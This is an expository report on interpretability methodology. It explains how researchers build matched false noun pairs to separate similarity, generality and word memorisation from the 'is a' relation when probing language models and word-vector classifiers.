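# Matched Counterfactual Noun Pairs: Separating Similarity from Abstraction Inside Language Models

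## What are similarity, relatedness and abstraction?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict words by training on a lot of text. Researchers often ask whether such a model represents a relation between concepts, such as the one that makes "a raven is a bird" true. A common test is to run true and false sentences through the model, record some of its internal numbers, and look for a difference between the two groups. Matched counterfactual noun pairs are a control for this test. They are false pairs chosen to resemble the true ones in a particular respect, so that this respect can't explain the difference.

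Suppose a measurement inside a model differs between "ravens are birds" and "ravens are chairs". The model may represent the fact that ravens belong to one category and not the other. But "raven" and "bird" also appear in the same sorts of text, while "raven" and "chair" mostly don't, so the measurement could be tracking how similar the two words are. Or it could depend only on how general the second noun is. "Bird" covers thousands of species, and if the measurement tracks only that generality, it would hardly change if "sofas" replaced "ravens".

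### The "is a" relation and WordNet

In a true "is a" pair, linguists call the more general noun the hypernym (bird) and the more specific one the hyponym (raven). Two nouns directly under the same hypernym are sister terms, or co-hyponyms. Here is a small piece of such a taxonomy, with many levels left out:

```
organism
├── animal
│   └── bird
│       ├── raven
│       └── crow
└── person
```

Raven and crow are sister terms, and so are animal and person. An "is a" claim is true if the second noun is above the first in the hierarchy. Bird and animal are both above raven, so a raven is a bird and an animal. Person is at the same level as animal but is not above raven, so a raven is not a person.

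Most work on this question takes its taxonomy from WordNet, a database of English built at Princeton University. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that stand for one sense. Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, counted more than 118,000 word forms and more than 90,000 senses. He described hyponymy and hypernymy as inverse, transitive relations between synsets. Transitive means that if a raven is a bird and a bird is an animal, then a raven is an animal. The relation is also asymmetric, because not every bird is a raven.

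WordNet is less tidy than the drawing. It links senses, so a word with several senses appears in several places. For example, "leaf" can mean a plant organ, a sheet of paper or the hinged section of a table. One sense can also have two hypernyms. The first sense of "letter" falls under "document", which leads up to physical entities, and under "text", which leads up to abstractions. Anyone who takes noun pairs from WordNet has to choose a sense for each noun and a path to follow.

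### Similarity as an angle between vectors

Lexicographers decided what WordNet records, but similarity is usually measured from text. This measure relies on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". A reader who sees ongchoi described as having leaves, sautéed with garlic and served over rice will guess that it is a leafy green like spinach, because the word "spinach" appears in similar contexts.

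To turn this into arithmetic, take each occurrence of a word in a large body of text and count the words that appear within, say, four places on either side. The list of counts is the word's vector. Jurafsky and Martin give counts from Wikipedia, of which these are a small part. Each column belongs to one word's vector, and each row to one neighbouring word:

| | digital | information | cherry |
|---|---|---|---|
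| computer | 1,670 | 3,325 | 2 |
| data | 1,683 | 3,982 | 8 |
| pie | 5 | 5 | 442 |

The standard way to compare two vectors v and w is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{v\cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}=\frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

The top of the fraction is large when both words have high counts in the same rows. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors keeps frequent words, which have longer vectors, from looking similar to everything. With raw counts, the result lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.996 for "digital" and "information", and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

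Newer methods such as word2vec replace the long lists of counts with short vectors, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers. A program learns these vectors by predicting which words occur near each other. Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector, while in a model such as BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, a word's vector changes with the sentence around it. The cosine is calculated the same way for all these vectors, but learned vectors can contain negative numbers, so their cosine can be as low as −1.

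The cosine of two words is the same whichever comes first, because multiplication doesn't depend on order. But "a raven is a bird" is true while "a bird is a raven" is false, so no cutoff on the cosine could define the "is a" relation.

A high cosine also doesn't show how two words are related. *Inclusive yet Selective* (Roller, Erk and Boleda, 2014) lists cat, animal, puppy, tail and owner as typical nearest neighbours of "dog". Cat is a sister term, animal a hypernym and puppy a hyponym, while a tail is part of a dog and an owner is someone who has one. The paper also uses BLESS, a set of 200 concrete nouns paired with other nouns in known relations. For each noun, it compares the cosines of the closest sister term, hypernym, part and unrelated word, using vectors built from narrow windows, whole sentences or grammatical relations. Sister terms were closest with all three kinds of vectors,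 followed by hypernyms. So if a measurement inside a model reflected only closeness, raven and crow should look at least as much like a true pair as raven and bird do.

Word counts contain some hints about which of two nouns is more general. A general noun should occur wherever its hyponyms occur, and in other places too. For example, people write about "animal rights" but rarely about "dog rights". Several measures are based on this asymmetry. Roller and colleagues found that these measures ranked hypernyms above sister terms with the vectors built from grammatical relations, but favoured sister terms with the other two kinds.

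### Similar words and related words

"Tail" and "owner" are on the list for "dog" because they are related to it. Relatedness is broader than similarity and covers any association in meaning, including parts and wholes (car, wheel) and things that share a situation (dog, bone). Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014), in *SimLex-999*, explain the difference using a car, which is similar to a bike because both have wheels and carry people, but only related to petrol because the two have almost nothing in common.

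Older test sets mixed similarity with relatedness. In WordSim-353, then the most popular collection of human similarity ratings, coffee and cup scored higher than car and train. Raters were asked for a "similarity score", but the top of the scale was defined as "very closely related", and they rated accordingly. For SimLex-999, Hill and colleagues paid 500 people to rate 999 pairs of nouns, verbs or adjectives, and around 50 people rated each pair. They were told that related things need not be similar, with car and crash as an example. On a scale from 0 to 10, vanish and disappear score 9.8, muscle and bone 3.65, and hole and agreement 0.3.

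The distinction is harder to apply to large sets of word pairs, because similarity and relatedness usually occur together. Hill and colleagues took about 72,000 pairs from a word association experiment and found a rank correlation of 0.65 between the strength of each association and how close the two words were in WordNet. Still, more than a tenth of the pairs, including refrigerator and food, were far apart in WordNet. All the language models they tested captured association better than similarity.

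A cosine, this report's ordinary measure of distributional similarity, therefore usually reflects some relatedness too. How much may depend on the counting window. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment in which the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools when the window covered two words on each side, and "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy" when it covered five. However, Hill and colleagues found no evidence that narrower windows made models better at capturing similarity, so a small window does not guarantee that a cosine excludes relatedness.

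Similarity would still differ from "is a" even with all relatedness removed. SimLex-999 drew on word pairs that include a hypernym with its hyponym (body, abdomen), sister terms (cat, dog) and near synonyms (deodorant, antiperspirant), and people can reasonably call any of these similar.

### How general a noun is

The third explanation for the raven result was the generality of the second noun. *Beyond concreteness* (Bolognesi, 2025) separates this meaning of "abstraction" from a second one, a lack of concreteness. "Animal" is abstract compared with "fish" because it is more general, while "beauty" is abstract compared with "necklace" because nobody can touch it. "Tree" and "black oak" are equally concrete, though "tree" is much more general. From here on, abstraction level means only how general a noun is within a taxonomy.

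The two properties overlap less than one might expect. Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli (2020), in *On abstraction*, compared them for 13,518 English nouns, using people's ratings for concreteness and WordNet for specificity, the opposite of generality. Their simplest measure of specificity is

$$\text{specificity}=\frac{1+d}{20}$$

where d is the number of direct and indirect hypernyms above the noun and 20 is the greatest depth of WordNet's noun hierarchy. A noun with nine hypernyms above it would score 0.5. Two other measures also took into account how many nouns lie below. Depending on the measure, the rank correlation with concreteness ran from 0.27 to 0.36. A researcher who matched nouns on concreteness alone would therefore leave most of the variation in generality uncontrolled.

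Such scores can also come from human judgments instead of WordNet. Ravelli, Bolognesi and Caselli (2024), in *Specificity ratings for English data*, showed people four words at a time and asked for the most specific and the most general. In the practice question, the right answers were "muffin" and "object". These judgments gave each of roughly a thousand words a score that doesn't depend on how a database is organized.

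Abstraction level matters for studying language models because it is reflected in how nouns are used in text. Bolognesi describes work on Italian and English in which general nouns appeared in a wider range of contexts than specific nouns, whether or not the nouns were concrete. A model trained on text could therefore learn that "animal" is a general word without connecting it to ravens.

### The parts of a model

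BERT and nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a plural such as "ravens" may become two tokens. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains, each layer adds to what earlier layers produced rather than overwriting it. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for a given input.

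Every layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights that determine how much it takes from the other tokens. If a head gives "birds" a high weight when it updates "ravens", a lot of what it adds to the vector for "ravens" comes from "birds". These weights are easy to extract and plot, but they may not show what the model relied on. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews several experiments that changed attention patterns drastically without changing the models' predictions.

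A head is a specific part of the architecture, whereas the "is a" relation would have to be what *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a feature, a variable that activations represent. The book treats any such feature as a hypothesis about the model. One way to test the hypothesis is with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the model's internal values. For example, *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) uses a separate probe for each layer to show where a property becomes readable.

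In *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information*, Klubička and Kelleher (2023) ran a closely related experiment on fixed word vectors rather than a transformer. They joined the vectors of a hypernym and its hyponym end to end and trained a probe to predict which was which. With word2vec vectors learned from news text, the probe scored 0.92, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Part of such a score could come from lexical memorisation, in which the classifier learns that "animal" is usually a hypernym and ignores the other word.

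A successful probe also can't show that the model uses the information. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) points out that probing measures correlation, so a probe may find something that plays no part in the model's predictions. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers use causal interventions, in which they change internal values during a run and check whether the output changes as predicted. For example, someone who suspects that a certain head handles category membership might switch it off and see whether the model still completes "a raven is a kind of" with "bird".

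### What "counterfactual" means here

In this report, a counterfactual is a false noun pair placed in the same sentence frame as a true one. This is narrower than the use in philosophy, where a counterfactual is usually a statement about what would have happened if things had been different. The narrower use comes from *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs*, in which Regneri, Abdelhalim and Laue (2024) looked for the "is a" relation in BERT's attention. One of their five frames gives "I like ravens and other animals" for the true pair. Replacing only the last noun gives the counterfactuals "I like ravens and other people" and "I like ravens and other crows".

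Raven and person form an abstraction-matched counterfactual, because "person" is about as general as "animal". Raven and crow form a similarity-matched one, because sister terms appear in many of the same contexts. The pair from the opening example, raven and chair, was matched on neither abstraction nor similarity. Both matched sentences sound odd, and a model might also pick up on this difference from the true sentence. Regneri and colleagues consider the two about equally wrong, so oddness alone shouldn't separate the two kinds of counterfactual, but they report no reader ratings to confirm this.

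## How can a classifier spot category words without learning the relation?

In the early 2010s, researchers began to train classifiers to recognise "is a" pairs from fixed word vectors, and the first results looked good. Then Levy, Remus and colleagues argued in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (2015) that these classifiers mostly recognised words that name broad categories, such as "animal", and that the other word in the pair made little difference. A high score at telling true pairs from false ones was therefore weak evidence that a classifier had learned the relation, unless the false pairs also ended in category words.

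Levy and colleagues worked with ordered pairs of words, x and y. In a true "is a" pair, x is the hyponym and y the hypernym. They used five datasets and named four of them after their first authors:

| Dataset | Pairs | True pairs | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman 2010 | 2,940 | 880 | Nouns with similar contexts, labelled by hand |
| BLESS 2011 | 14,547 | 1,337 | Hypernyms against parts, sister terms and random nouns |
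| Baroni 2012 | 2,770 | 1,385 | Hypernym pairs from WordNet, and the same words re-paired |
| Turney 2014 | 1,692 | 920 | Examples of 79 relations, some of which count as inference |
| Levy 2014 | 12,602 | 945 | Nouns from hand-labelled medical statements |

In BLESS and the Baroni set, every true pair is a hypernym pair. The other three datasets also include broader inferences as true pairs, such as "coat" to "warmth".

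The vectors came from Wikipedia, in nine versions that differed in what counted as a context and how contexts became numbers. Each classifier received a pair in one of four forms: the vectors of x and y joined end to end (concatenation), the vector of y minus that of x (difference), x alone, or y alone. Levy and colleagues scored the classifiers with F1, which combines precision P, the share of accepted pairs that are true, and recall R, the share of true pairs that the classifier accepts:

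$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

### Memorising the second word

To test how well a classifier could do by lexical memorisation alone, Levy and colleagues trained classifiers on the identity of y, with no information about x. They represented y as a one-hot vector, a list with one place for each word in the vocabulary and a 1 in the place for y, which contains no information about y's meaning or contexts. They split the pairs at random, so many words appeared in both the training and the test set.

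On BLESS, these classifiers reached an F1 of .960, and the score stayed the same when Levy and colleagues added the vectors learned from Wikipedia. The added vectors raised F1 by .068 to .164 on the other four datasets, but the classifiers there also got most of their score from the identity of one word.

Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016) show in *HyperLex* how this affects individual pairs. They asked people to rate 2,616 pairs from 0 to 10 on the degree to which X is a type of Y. They then trained two linear regression models to predict the ratings from concatenated word vectors. Only the second, ridge regression, penalises large weights.

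| Pair | People | Least squares | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant, animal | 0.13 | 6.95 | 7.39 |
| rib, animal | 0.35 | 6.94 | 7.08 |
| mammal, animal | 10.0 | 7.14 | 7.43 |

People put "plant" and "mammal" at opposite ends of the scale, but the models rated both about 7 because both pairs end in "animal".

### Keeping test words out of training

The obvious remedy is a lexical split, in which no word occurs in both the training and the test set. Levy and colleagues randomly divided the vocabulary into training and test words, and kept only pairs whose two words were in the same group. If "animal" is a training word and "raven" a test word, the pair (raven, animal) is discarded. This removed about half of each dataset.

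The table below gives the F1 scores after the split. The last column is the score for accepting every pair, calculated from the dataset sizes by assuming the test set has the same share of true pairs as the whole dataset.

| Dataset | Best supervised method | Vector of y only | Cosine of x and y | Accept every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman 2010 | .408 | .375 | .461 | .461 |
| BLESS 2011 | .665 | .637 | .197 | .168 |
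| Baroni 2012 | .774 | .663 | .788 | .667 |
| Turney 2014 | .696 | .649 | .642 | .704 |
| Levy 2014 | .324 | .324 | .231 | .140 |

On four of the five datasets, a classifier given only y's vector came within 5 points of the best method. It could not have memorised the test words, so it must have learned something that category words have in common. On the fifth, the Baroni set, the false pairs reuse the words of the true ones, and the classifier did about as well as accepting every pair.

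Plain cosine, which needs no training apart from a cutoff, beat every supervised method in this comparison on the Kotlerman and Baroni sets. On the Kotlerman set, however, its score of .461 only matches the score for accepting every pair. All the pairs in that set are similar, so a similarity measure can do little to separate them. Cosine is more useful on the Baroni set, where the false pairs are re-paired nouns that are mostly unrelated and so less similar than the true pairs. The shortcut that works therefore depends on the false pairs. On BLESS it is how general y is, and on the Baroni set it is how similar the two words are.

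A lexical split also leaves less training data. In *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016) built a dataset of 70,679 pairs. Their best supervised classifier scored .746 on a random split and .637 on a lexical one, but the lexical split reduced the training set from 49,475 pairs to 20,335, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop. They add that in practice at least one of the two words has usually appeared in training, so it is useful for a system to have learned that "animal" is often a hypernym. That is a fair point about building a tool, but it doesn't help determine whether the classifier has learned the relation.

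### Is a banana an animal?

Levy and colleagues called words such as "animal" prototypical hypernyms, and suspected that the classifiers recognised these whatever x was. They tested this with mismatched pairs such as (banana, animal). From the true pairs in a test set, T⁺, they collected all the first words and all the second words. They then formed every combination and removed the pairs already in T⁺:

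$$S=(T^+_x\times T^+_y)\setminus T^+$$

Each pair in S joins a plausible hyponym to a plausible hypernym, but usually the wrong one. If a classifier depends only on y, it should accept about the same share of S as of T⁺. Levy and colleagues called the share of S that a classifier accepts its match error, and compared it with recall across all their datasets and configurations. The points lay close to the line

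$$\text{match error}=0.935\times\text{recall}$$

On this line, a classifier that accepted 80% of the true pairs would also accept about 75% of the mismatched ones. The real error may be slightly lower, because some pairs in S could be true by accident. For example, (raven, animal) could be in S if the test set listed only (raven, bird). But a few such cases could hardly explain a slope so close to 1.

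*Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (2015) reports a similar weakness in classifiers trained on difference vectors, again with separate training and test vocabularies. Precision fell rapidly as the researchers added random word pairs to the test data. Including false pairs in the training data improved precision, but the classifiers then missed many more true pairs.

A classifier can recognise a category word that was not in its training data by the contexts the word appears in. Levy and colleagues looked at which contexts of y carried the most weight. Some were specific to one dataset, such as "psychosomatic" in the medical one, but others are typical of category words in general: "other" or "any" just before the word, or "such" just after it. The "such" context comes from phrases like "animals such as ravens", which linguists have long used to find hypernyms in text. A lexical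 split does not remove this clue, because unfamiliar category words also occur before "such as".

### Why joined vectors contain no comparison

The mismatched pairs fool these classifiers for a reason that is visible in the algebra. Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, give the shorter version. A linear classifier multiplies each number in its input by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cutoff. If the input is x followed by y, the weights also fall into two parts, a for x and b for y:

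$$\text{score}(x,y)=a\cdot x+b\cdot y$$

The first term is the same whatever y is, and the second is the same whatever x is. Now take two true pairs, (raven, animal) and (banana, fruit), and exchange their second words:

$$\text{score}(\text{raven, animal})+\text{score}(\text{banana, fruit})=\text{score}(\text{raven, fruit})+\text{score}(\text{banana, animal})$$

Both sides contain the same four terms, so they are equal for any weights. To get all four pairs right, the classifier would have to score both pairs on the left above the cutoff and both on the right below it, which is impossible because the sums are equal. More training data can't change this. Difference vectors have the same problem, because w·(y − x) equals w·y − w·x.

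Levy and colleagues made the argument for support vector machines, which classify a new pair by measuring how much it resembles certain training pairs. The function that measures resemblance is the kernel. For a new pair (x, y) and a training pair (xₛ, yₛ), the linear kernel of the concatenated vectors is

$$K_{\text{concat}}=x\cdot x_s+y\cdot y_s$$

All the vectors have length 1, so each product is a cosine. The first compares the two first words and the second compares the two second words. For (banana, animal), a training pair like (apple, fruit) gives a high first term and one like (raven, creature) a high second term. Both are true pairs, so both count in favour of accepting it. With difference vectors, multiplying out gives

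$$K_{\text{diff}}=(y-x)\cdot(y_s-x_s)=x\cdot x_s+y\cdot y_s-x\cdot y_s-y\cdot x_s$$

The two new terms compare the first word of one pair with the second word of the other. Neither formula contains x·y, the only product that would compare "banana" with "animal".

Levy and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they say that polynomial kernels have the same flaw because they also lack x·y. Squaring the concatenation kernel produces the product (x·xₛ)(y·yₛ), which is large only when both words match the same training pair. A classifier with this kernel could in principle learn which first words go with which second words, but only from examples.

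They also tried a repair, a new kernel that includes the missing comparison:

$$K_{\text{sim}}=(x\cdot y\;\,x_s\cdot y_s)^{\alpha/2}\,(x\cdot x_s\;\,y\cdot y_s)^{(1-\alpha)/2}$$

The first factor depends on how similar the words are within each pair, and the second on how similar the pairs are to each other. The number α sets the balance between them. With this kernel and another that contains x·y, match error fell to 0.618 times recall, which is still high. The new kernel raised F1 on the Baroni set from .769, the best linear result, to .859. It raised F1 on BLESS only from .665 to .687, and lowered it on the Turney set.

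Even if this kind of repair worked perfectly, a classifier that requires a general second word and similarity between the two words might still accept "a raven is a mammal".

Levy and colleagues suspected that the vectors lacked information about the relation. When a text mentions "animals such as ravens", the vector for "animal" records that "such" came after it, and the vector for "raven" records that "such" came before it. Neither records that the two nouns appeared together. This limit applies to vectors built separately for each word. When a transformer processes both nouns in the same sentence, attention can move information from one to the other, so a comparison is at least possible.

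### Do these classifiers only memorise?

Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016), in *Hypernyms under Siege*, disagreed with part of this account. When they repeated the experiment with a lexical split, performance did not fall dramatically. They suggest that Levy and colleagues' split left too little training data. Shwartz and colleagues discarded about 30% of the pairs instead of half, and used roughly 90% of the rest for training. They also point to a dataset in which each word occurs only once in each position, so memorising words doesn't help. Supervised methods did worse on it than on other datasets, but still well above chance.

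Their explanation is that the classifier learns regions of the vector space rather than particular words. For BLESS, for example, their training set contains "device" and their test set contains "appliance". These words have similar vectors, so a classifier that has learned to accept pairs ending in "device" will tend to accept pairs ending in "appliance" too.

But this is still knowledge about y alone, and Shwartz and colleagues confirmed it with their own mismatch test. They added 139 switched pairs, such as (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon), to a set of true and random pairs from BLESS. The best supervised classifier wrongly accepted 121 of them. Its average precision over the 100 top-ranked pairs, which measures how well it ranks true pairs first, dropped from .995 to .575, while an untrained measure based on the overlap between the two words' contexts rose from .818 to .882. BLESS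 makes the mistake easy because 1,185 true pairs in the larger part of their split shared only 129 second words. The two groups disagree about how the classifiers recognise category words, but they agree that the classifiers don't capture how x relates to y.

Roller and Erk reached a similar conclusion. If a classifier had only memorised its training words, those words should be the closest to its learned weights for y, but few of them were. The closest contexts were mostly phrases with "such as" or "including", so Roller and Erk describe the classifier as a detector of hypernym-like contexts. They then built a model that combined such detectors with the similarity of the two words, and removed each part in turn. On BLESS, F1 fell by .136 without the detectors and by .061 without similarity. On the Baroni set, it fell by .099 without similarity and rose slightly without the detectors. This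 supports the earlier point that the choice of false pairs determines which clue is useful.

### The same problem in language models

Newer vectors don't remove the problem. In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (2020), Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues trained probes on BERT's vectors for two nouns. They chose similar nouns for the false pairs so that similarity alone wouldn't work. Their probe received both vectors and the products of their matching numbers. Accuracy was above 90% when the test hypernyms had occurred in training, but below 60% when all the test words were new, a setting where guessing gives 50%.

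These figures come from the summary by Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, who criticise concatenation for much the same reason as Levy and colleagues did. Their own probe computes

$$z_r=x^{\top}W_r\,y$$

where the matrix W has a learned weight for every combination of a number in x with a number in y. There is one such matrix for each of six relations and one for unrelated pairs, and the probe chooses the highest score. No word occurs in both training and test, even in another form such as a plural. The researchers also subtract the score of an identical probe trained on random vectors, which removes whatever the probe could get from the labels alone.

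With the final-layer vectors of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, the F1 for hypernymy was only .25 above this control, compared with .12 above for fixed word vectors. These numbers are not comparable with those of Levy and colleagues, because choosing among seven options is harder than answering yes or no. The results suggest that the newer vectors contain more information about the relation than fixed ones, but a probe that can compare the two words still recovers it poorly for words it wasn't trained on.

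### What a later experiment has to exclude

Before anyone attributes a difference between true and false pairs to the "is a" relation, at least five other explanations need an answer:

- Similarity. The words of a true pair may just occur in more of the same contexts. Cosine alone scored .788 on the Baroni set, where accepting every pair would score about .667.
- Generality of the second noun. The measurement may respond to any broad category word, as the classifiers did when they accepted (rifle, animal).
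- Frequency. General words tend to be common. Vulić and colleagues took 940 true pairs and guessed that the more frequent word was the hypernym, which was right 76% of the time. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found that hypernyms in WordNet verb pairs were about three times as frequent as their hyponyms. They also asked four language models whether one statement follows from another, and all four did worse when word frequency pointed to the wrong answer. The largest, Llama 3 70B, fell from 84 to 71 on a scale where 100 is perfect.
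- Word identity. If the same words occur in training and test, a probe may have memorised them. A lexical split rules this out, but leaves generality untouched.
- Plausibility of the sentence. This problem didn't arise for Levy and colleagues, whose classifiers received only word vectors. Once the nouns are in a sentence, a model may react only to how odd the false version sounds.

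## How are matched counterfactual noun pairs built?

Researchers have two main ways to find false pairs that match the true ones. They can look for nouns in suitable positions in a taxonomy or rank nouns by a similarity score. Datasets from the early 2010s already used some of these ideas.

### Earlier recipes for false pairs

In *How we BLESSed distributional semantic evaluation*, Baroni and Lenci (2011) built a dataset, BLESS, to see which relations different word vectors favour. They chose 200 concrete nouns from 17 classes, such as birds, tools and vehicles, and avoided ambiguous words. For each noun they collected an average of about 7 hypernyms, 17 sister terms and 15 parts. For "alligator", these include "animal", "lizard" and "mouth".

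For each related word, Baroni and Lenci also drew a random word of the same part of speech and roughly the same frequency. A random word can still be related by chance, so at least two crowd workers checked each of about 15,000 pairs. Baroni and Lenci kept only the roughly 12,000 pairs that every worker judged unrelated.

Each kind of false pair in BLESS tests for a different shortcut. A classifier that depends on similarity will wrongly accept the sister terms, and one that depends on relatedness will accept the parts as well. The random nouns are easier to reject, but they are matched for frequency, so a classifier can't reject them just for being rare. BLESS doesn't control for generality. Few sister terms or parts are broad category words, so a classifier can do well by looking for words like "animal", as Levy and colleagues found. The hypernyms are also more common than the sister terms,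 averaging 138,000 occurrences in the source texts against 37,000.

One remedy is to use the same category words in the true and the false pairs. Baroni, Bernardi and colleagues (2012), in *Entailment above the word level in distributional semantics*, took hypernym pairs such as (pope, leader) from WordNet. They dropped the 20 broadest hypernyms, including "entity" and "object", which left 9,734 pairs. After checking these by hand, they kept 1,385. They made an equal number of false pairs by reversing a third of the true ones, as in (leader, pope), and shuffling words between pairs for the rest. They checked by hand that none of the false pairs was actually true.

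A reversed pair has the same cosine similarity as the original, so that measure can't distinguish them. A shuffled pair can end in the same category word as a true pair, so recognising that word isn't enough to identify a true pair. But each kind of false pair can still be detected by one shortcut, because a reversed pair ends in a specific word instead of a category word, and a shuffled pair usually joins dissimilar words.

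*Learning to Distinguish Hypernyms and Co-Hyponyms* (Weeds, Clarke and colleagues, 2014) says that a fair dataset should have as many false pairs as true ones, and that the false pairs should be just as similar. A classifier shouldn't be able to succeed by guessing that the more frequent word is the hypernym, or by using facts about individual words learned from the training pairs, such as that "animal" is near the top of the hierarchy.

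They included the last requirement because their classifiers appeared to rely on lexical memorisation. The classifiers were right more than 95% of the time on pairs from BLESS, but they did about as well when the researchers replaced each word's vector with 1,000 random numbers.

For their own dataset, Weeds and colleagues built 2,564 pairs from fairly common WordNet nouns, each with one dominant sense. Half are true pairs, a quarter are reversed pairs and a quarter are sister terms. Each word occurs at most once in the first position and once in the second, which rules out memorisation. On this dataset, random vectors scored at most 52% and cosine scored 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

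However, a classifier that received only the second word still reached 69%, not far below the best result of 75%. Reversed pairs and sister terms both tend to end in specific nouns, so a classifier still benefits from favoring pairs that end in general ones. This helps less than on BLESS, because a dataset that uses each word only once in second position soon runs out of broad categories. Shwartz and colleagues point out that many of the dataset's hypernyms are quite specific, as in (quirk, strangeness). Removing this clue altogether requires giving each true pair a false partner whose second noun is equally general.

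### Matching by position in a taxonomy

Regneri and colleagues made a partner of this kind for every true pair, and a second partner to control for similarity. The true pairs come from feature norms that the psychologist Ken McRae and colleagues published in 2005, for which 725 people described living and non-living things. Each feature in the norms has a label for its type, and Regneri and colleagues used all those labelled "superordinate", which name a category the thing belongs to.

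One noun can have several such features. For example, "raven" has both "bird" and "animal", and the dataset includes both pairs. Starting from people's descriptions keeps the pairs familiar. A full taxonomy would also include pairs like (robin, passerine), which a model might fail to recognise just because "passerine" is a rare word.

The researchers then looked up each pair in WordNet and kept the senses for which the second noun is above the first, directly or through intermediate levels. This settles many ambiguities. For example, if the second noun is "bird", "crane" has to mean the animal and not the machine.

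An abstraction-matched counterfactual keeps the first noun and replaces the hypernym with one of its sister terms, so (raven, animal) becomes (raven, person). Some nouns have more than one line of hypernyms, so a sister term can also be a hypernym of the first noun, and such a term must not be used. Each true pair gets its own replacement. For (raven, bird), it would have to be another kind of vertebrate, such as "mammal" or "reptile".

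To make a similarity-matched counterfactual, they replaced the hypernym with a sister term of the first noun, which turns (raven, animal) into (raven, crow). They didn't calculate similarity scores, and they describe the match as approximate. The choice of sister term doesn't depend on the hypernym, so (raven, bird) and (raven, animal) would both become (raven, crow).

A noun often has many sister terms, and each of these can have several synonyms. Regneri and colleagues chose the most frequent word from each set. Otherwise, they might have paired (raven, animal) with something like (raven, heterotroph), and a model could have reacted to the word's rarity. The rule keeps out rare words but doesn't match frequencies, so the false noun may be more common than the true one.

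Finally, they put every pair into five sentence frames, where X is the first noun and Y the second:

1. Xs are Ys.
2. That X is a Y.
3. I like Xs and other Ys.
4. The X, which was the largest Y among them, stood out.
5. I like Xs, particularly because they are Ys.

With the three raven pairs, the first and fourth frames give these sentences:

| Pair | Frame 1 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|
| True: raven, animal | Ravens are animals. | The raven, which was the largest animal among them, stood out. |
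| Abstraction-matched: raven, person | Ravens are people. | The raven, which was the largest person among them, stood out. |
| Similarity-matched: raven, crow | Ravens are crows. | The raven, which was the largest crow among them, stood out. |

The first two frames state the relation outright, while the others imply it. Frame 4, for example, presupposes that the raven is a Y. The words "and other" in frame 3 typically signal a category word, but they can't by themselves explain a difference between the sets, because they appear in all three sets. Each set contains 3,425 sentences (685 pairs in five frames).

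Some of the false pairs are not clearly false. Regneri and colleagues mention (spatula, tool) and (barn, shelter), which count as false in WordNet although many people would accept them. Their method is likely to produce such pairs. WordNet classes a spatula as a utensil and lists utensils and tools side by side under "implement", so "tool" is a natural replacement for "utensil", but people don't separate such neighbouring categories in everyday speech. The similarity-matched set may have a similar problem. Ravens belong to the crow family, so "ravens are crows" is not as plainly wrong as "ravens are people".

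Regneri and colleagues left the leaks in the data and don't report how many there are. The leaks probably make the sets harder to tell apart, because some sentences in the false sets are true in ordinary speech. They are therefore more likely to hide a difference than to create one.

### Matching by similarity score

In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) studied when models extend a property from a category to something else. They used a made-up property so that the models couldn't already know the answer. A typical question is whether robins are daxable, given that birds are daxable. To make the false pairs, they kept the category, "birds", and replaced "robins" with something that isn't a bird.

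Rodriguez and colleagues took their nouns from THINGS, a collection of 1,854 objects with category labels, made for psychological experiments. Some objects belong to several categories, such as a cat, which is both an animal and a mammal, and they made a separate pair for each category. They left out objects for which they found no valid sense in WordNet. The result was 2,016 true pairs, covering 44 categories and 1,281 objects.

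The false pairs for a category with k members combine the category with the k/2 objects outside it that are most similar to it and the k/2 that are least similar. "Bird" has 28 members in this data, so its false pairs use the 14 non-birds most similar to birds and the 14 least similar. Every category therefore has as many false pairs as true ones, which brings the total to 4,032.

Rodriguez and colleagues did this twice, using a different measure of similarity each time. The first measure uses word-sense vectors, which combine the vectors that the language model ALBERT produces for a word when it has a particular sense. This is a form of distributional similarity, but it distinguishes between senses of the same word, such as the bat that flies and the bat that hits a ball.

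The second measure, SPoSE, comes from human judgements. People saw three objects, such as a crow, a sparrow and a ship, and chose the one least like the other two. Researchers then fitted a vector of 49 numbers for each object to these choices. Similarities computed from these vectors correlate at up to 0.9 with people's own similarity judgements. SPoSE has no vectors for categories such as "bird", so Rodriguez and colleagues averaged the vectors of each category's members. For both measures, the similarity score is the cosine between two vectors.

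Here are some of their examples for "bird", in order of SPoSE similarity:

| Object | Similarity to "bird" | Is it a bird? |
|---|---|---|
| eagle | 0.95 | yes |
| bee | 0.92 | no |
| pelican | 0.90 | yes |
| gazelle | 0.87 | no |
| penguin | 0.82 | yes |
| cabinet | 0.08 | no |

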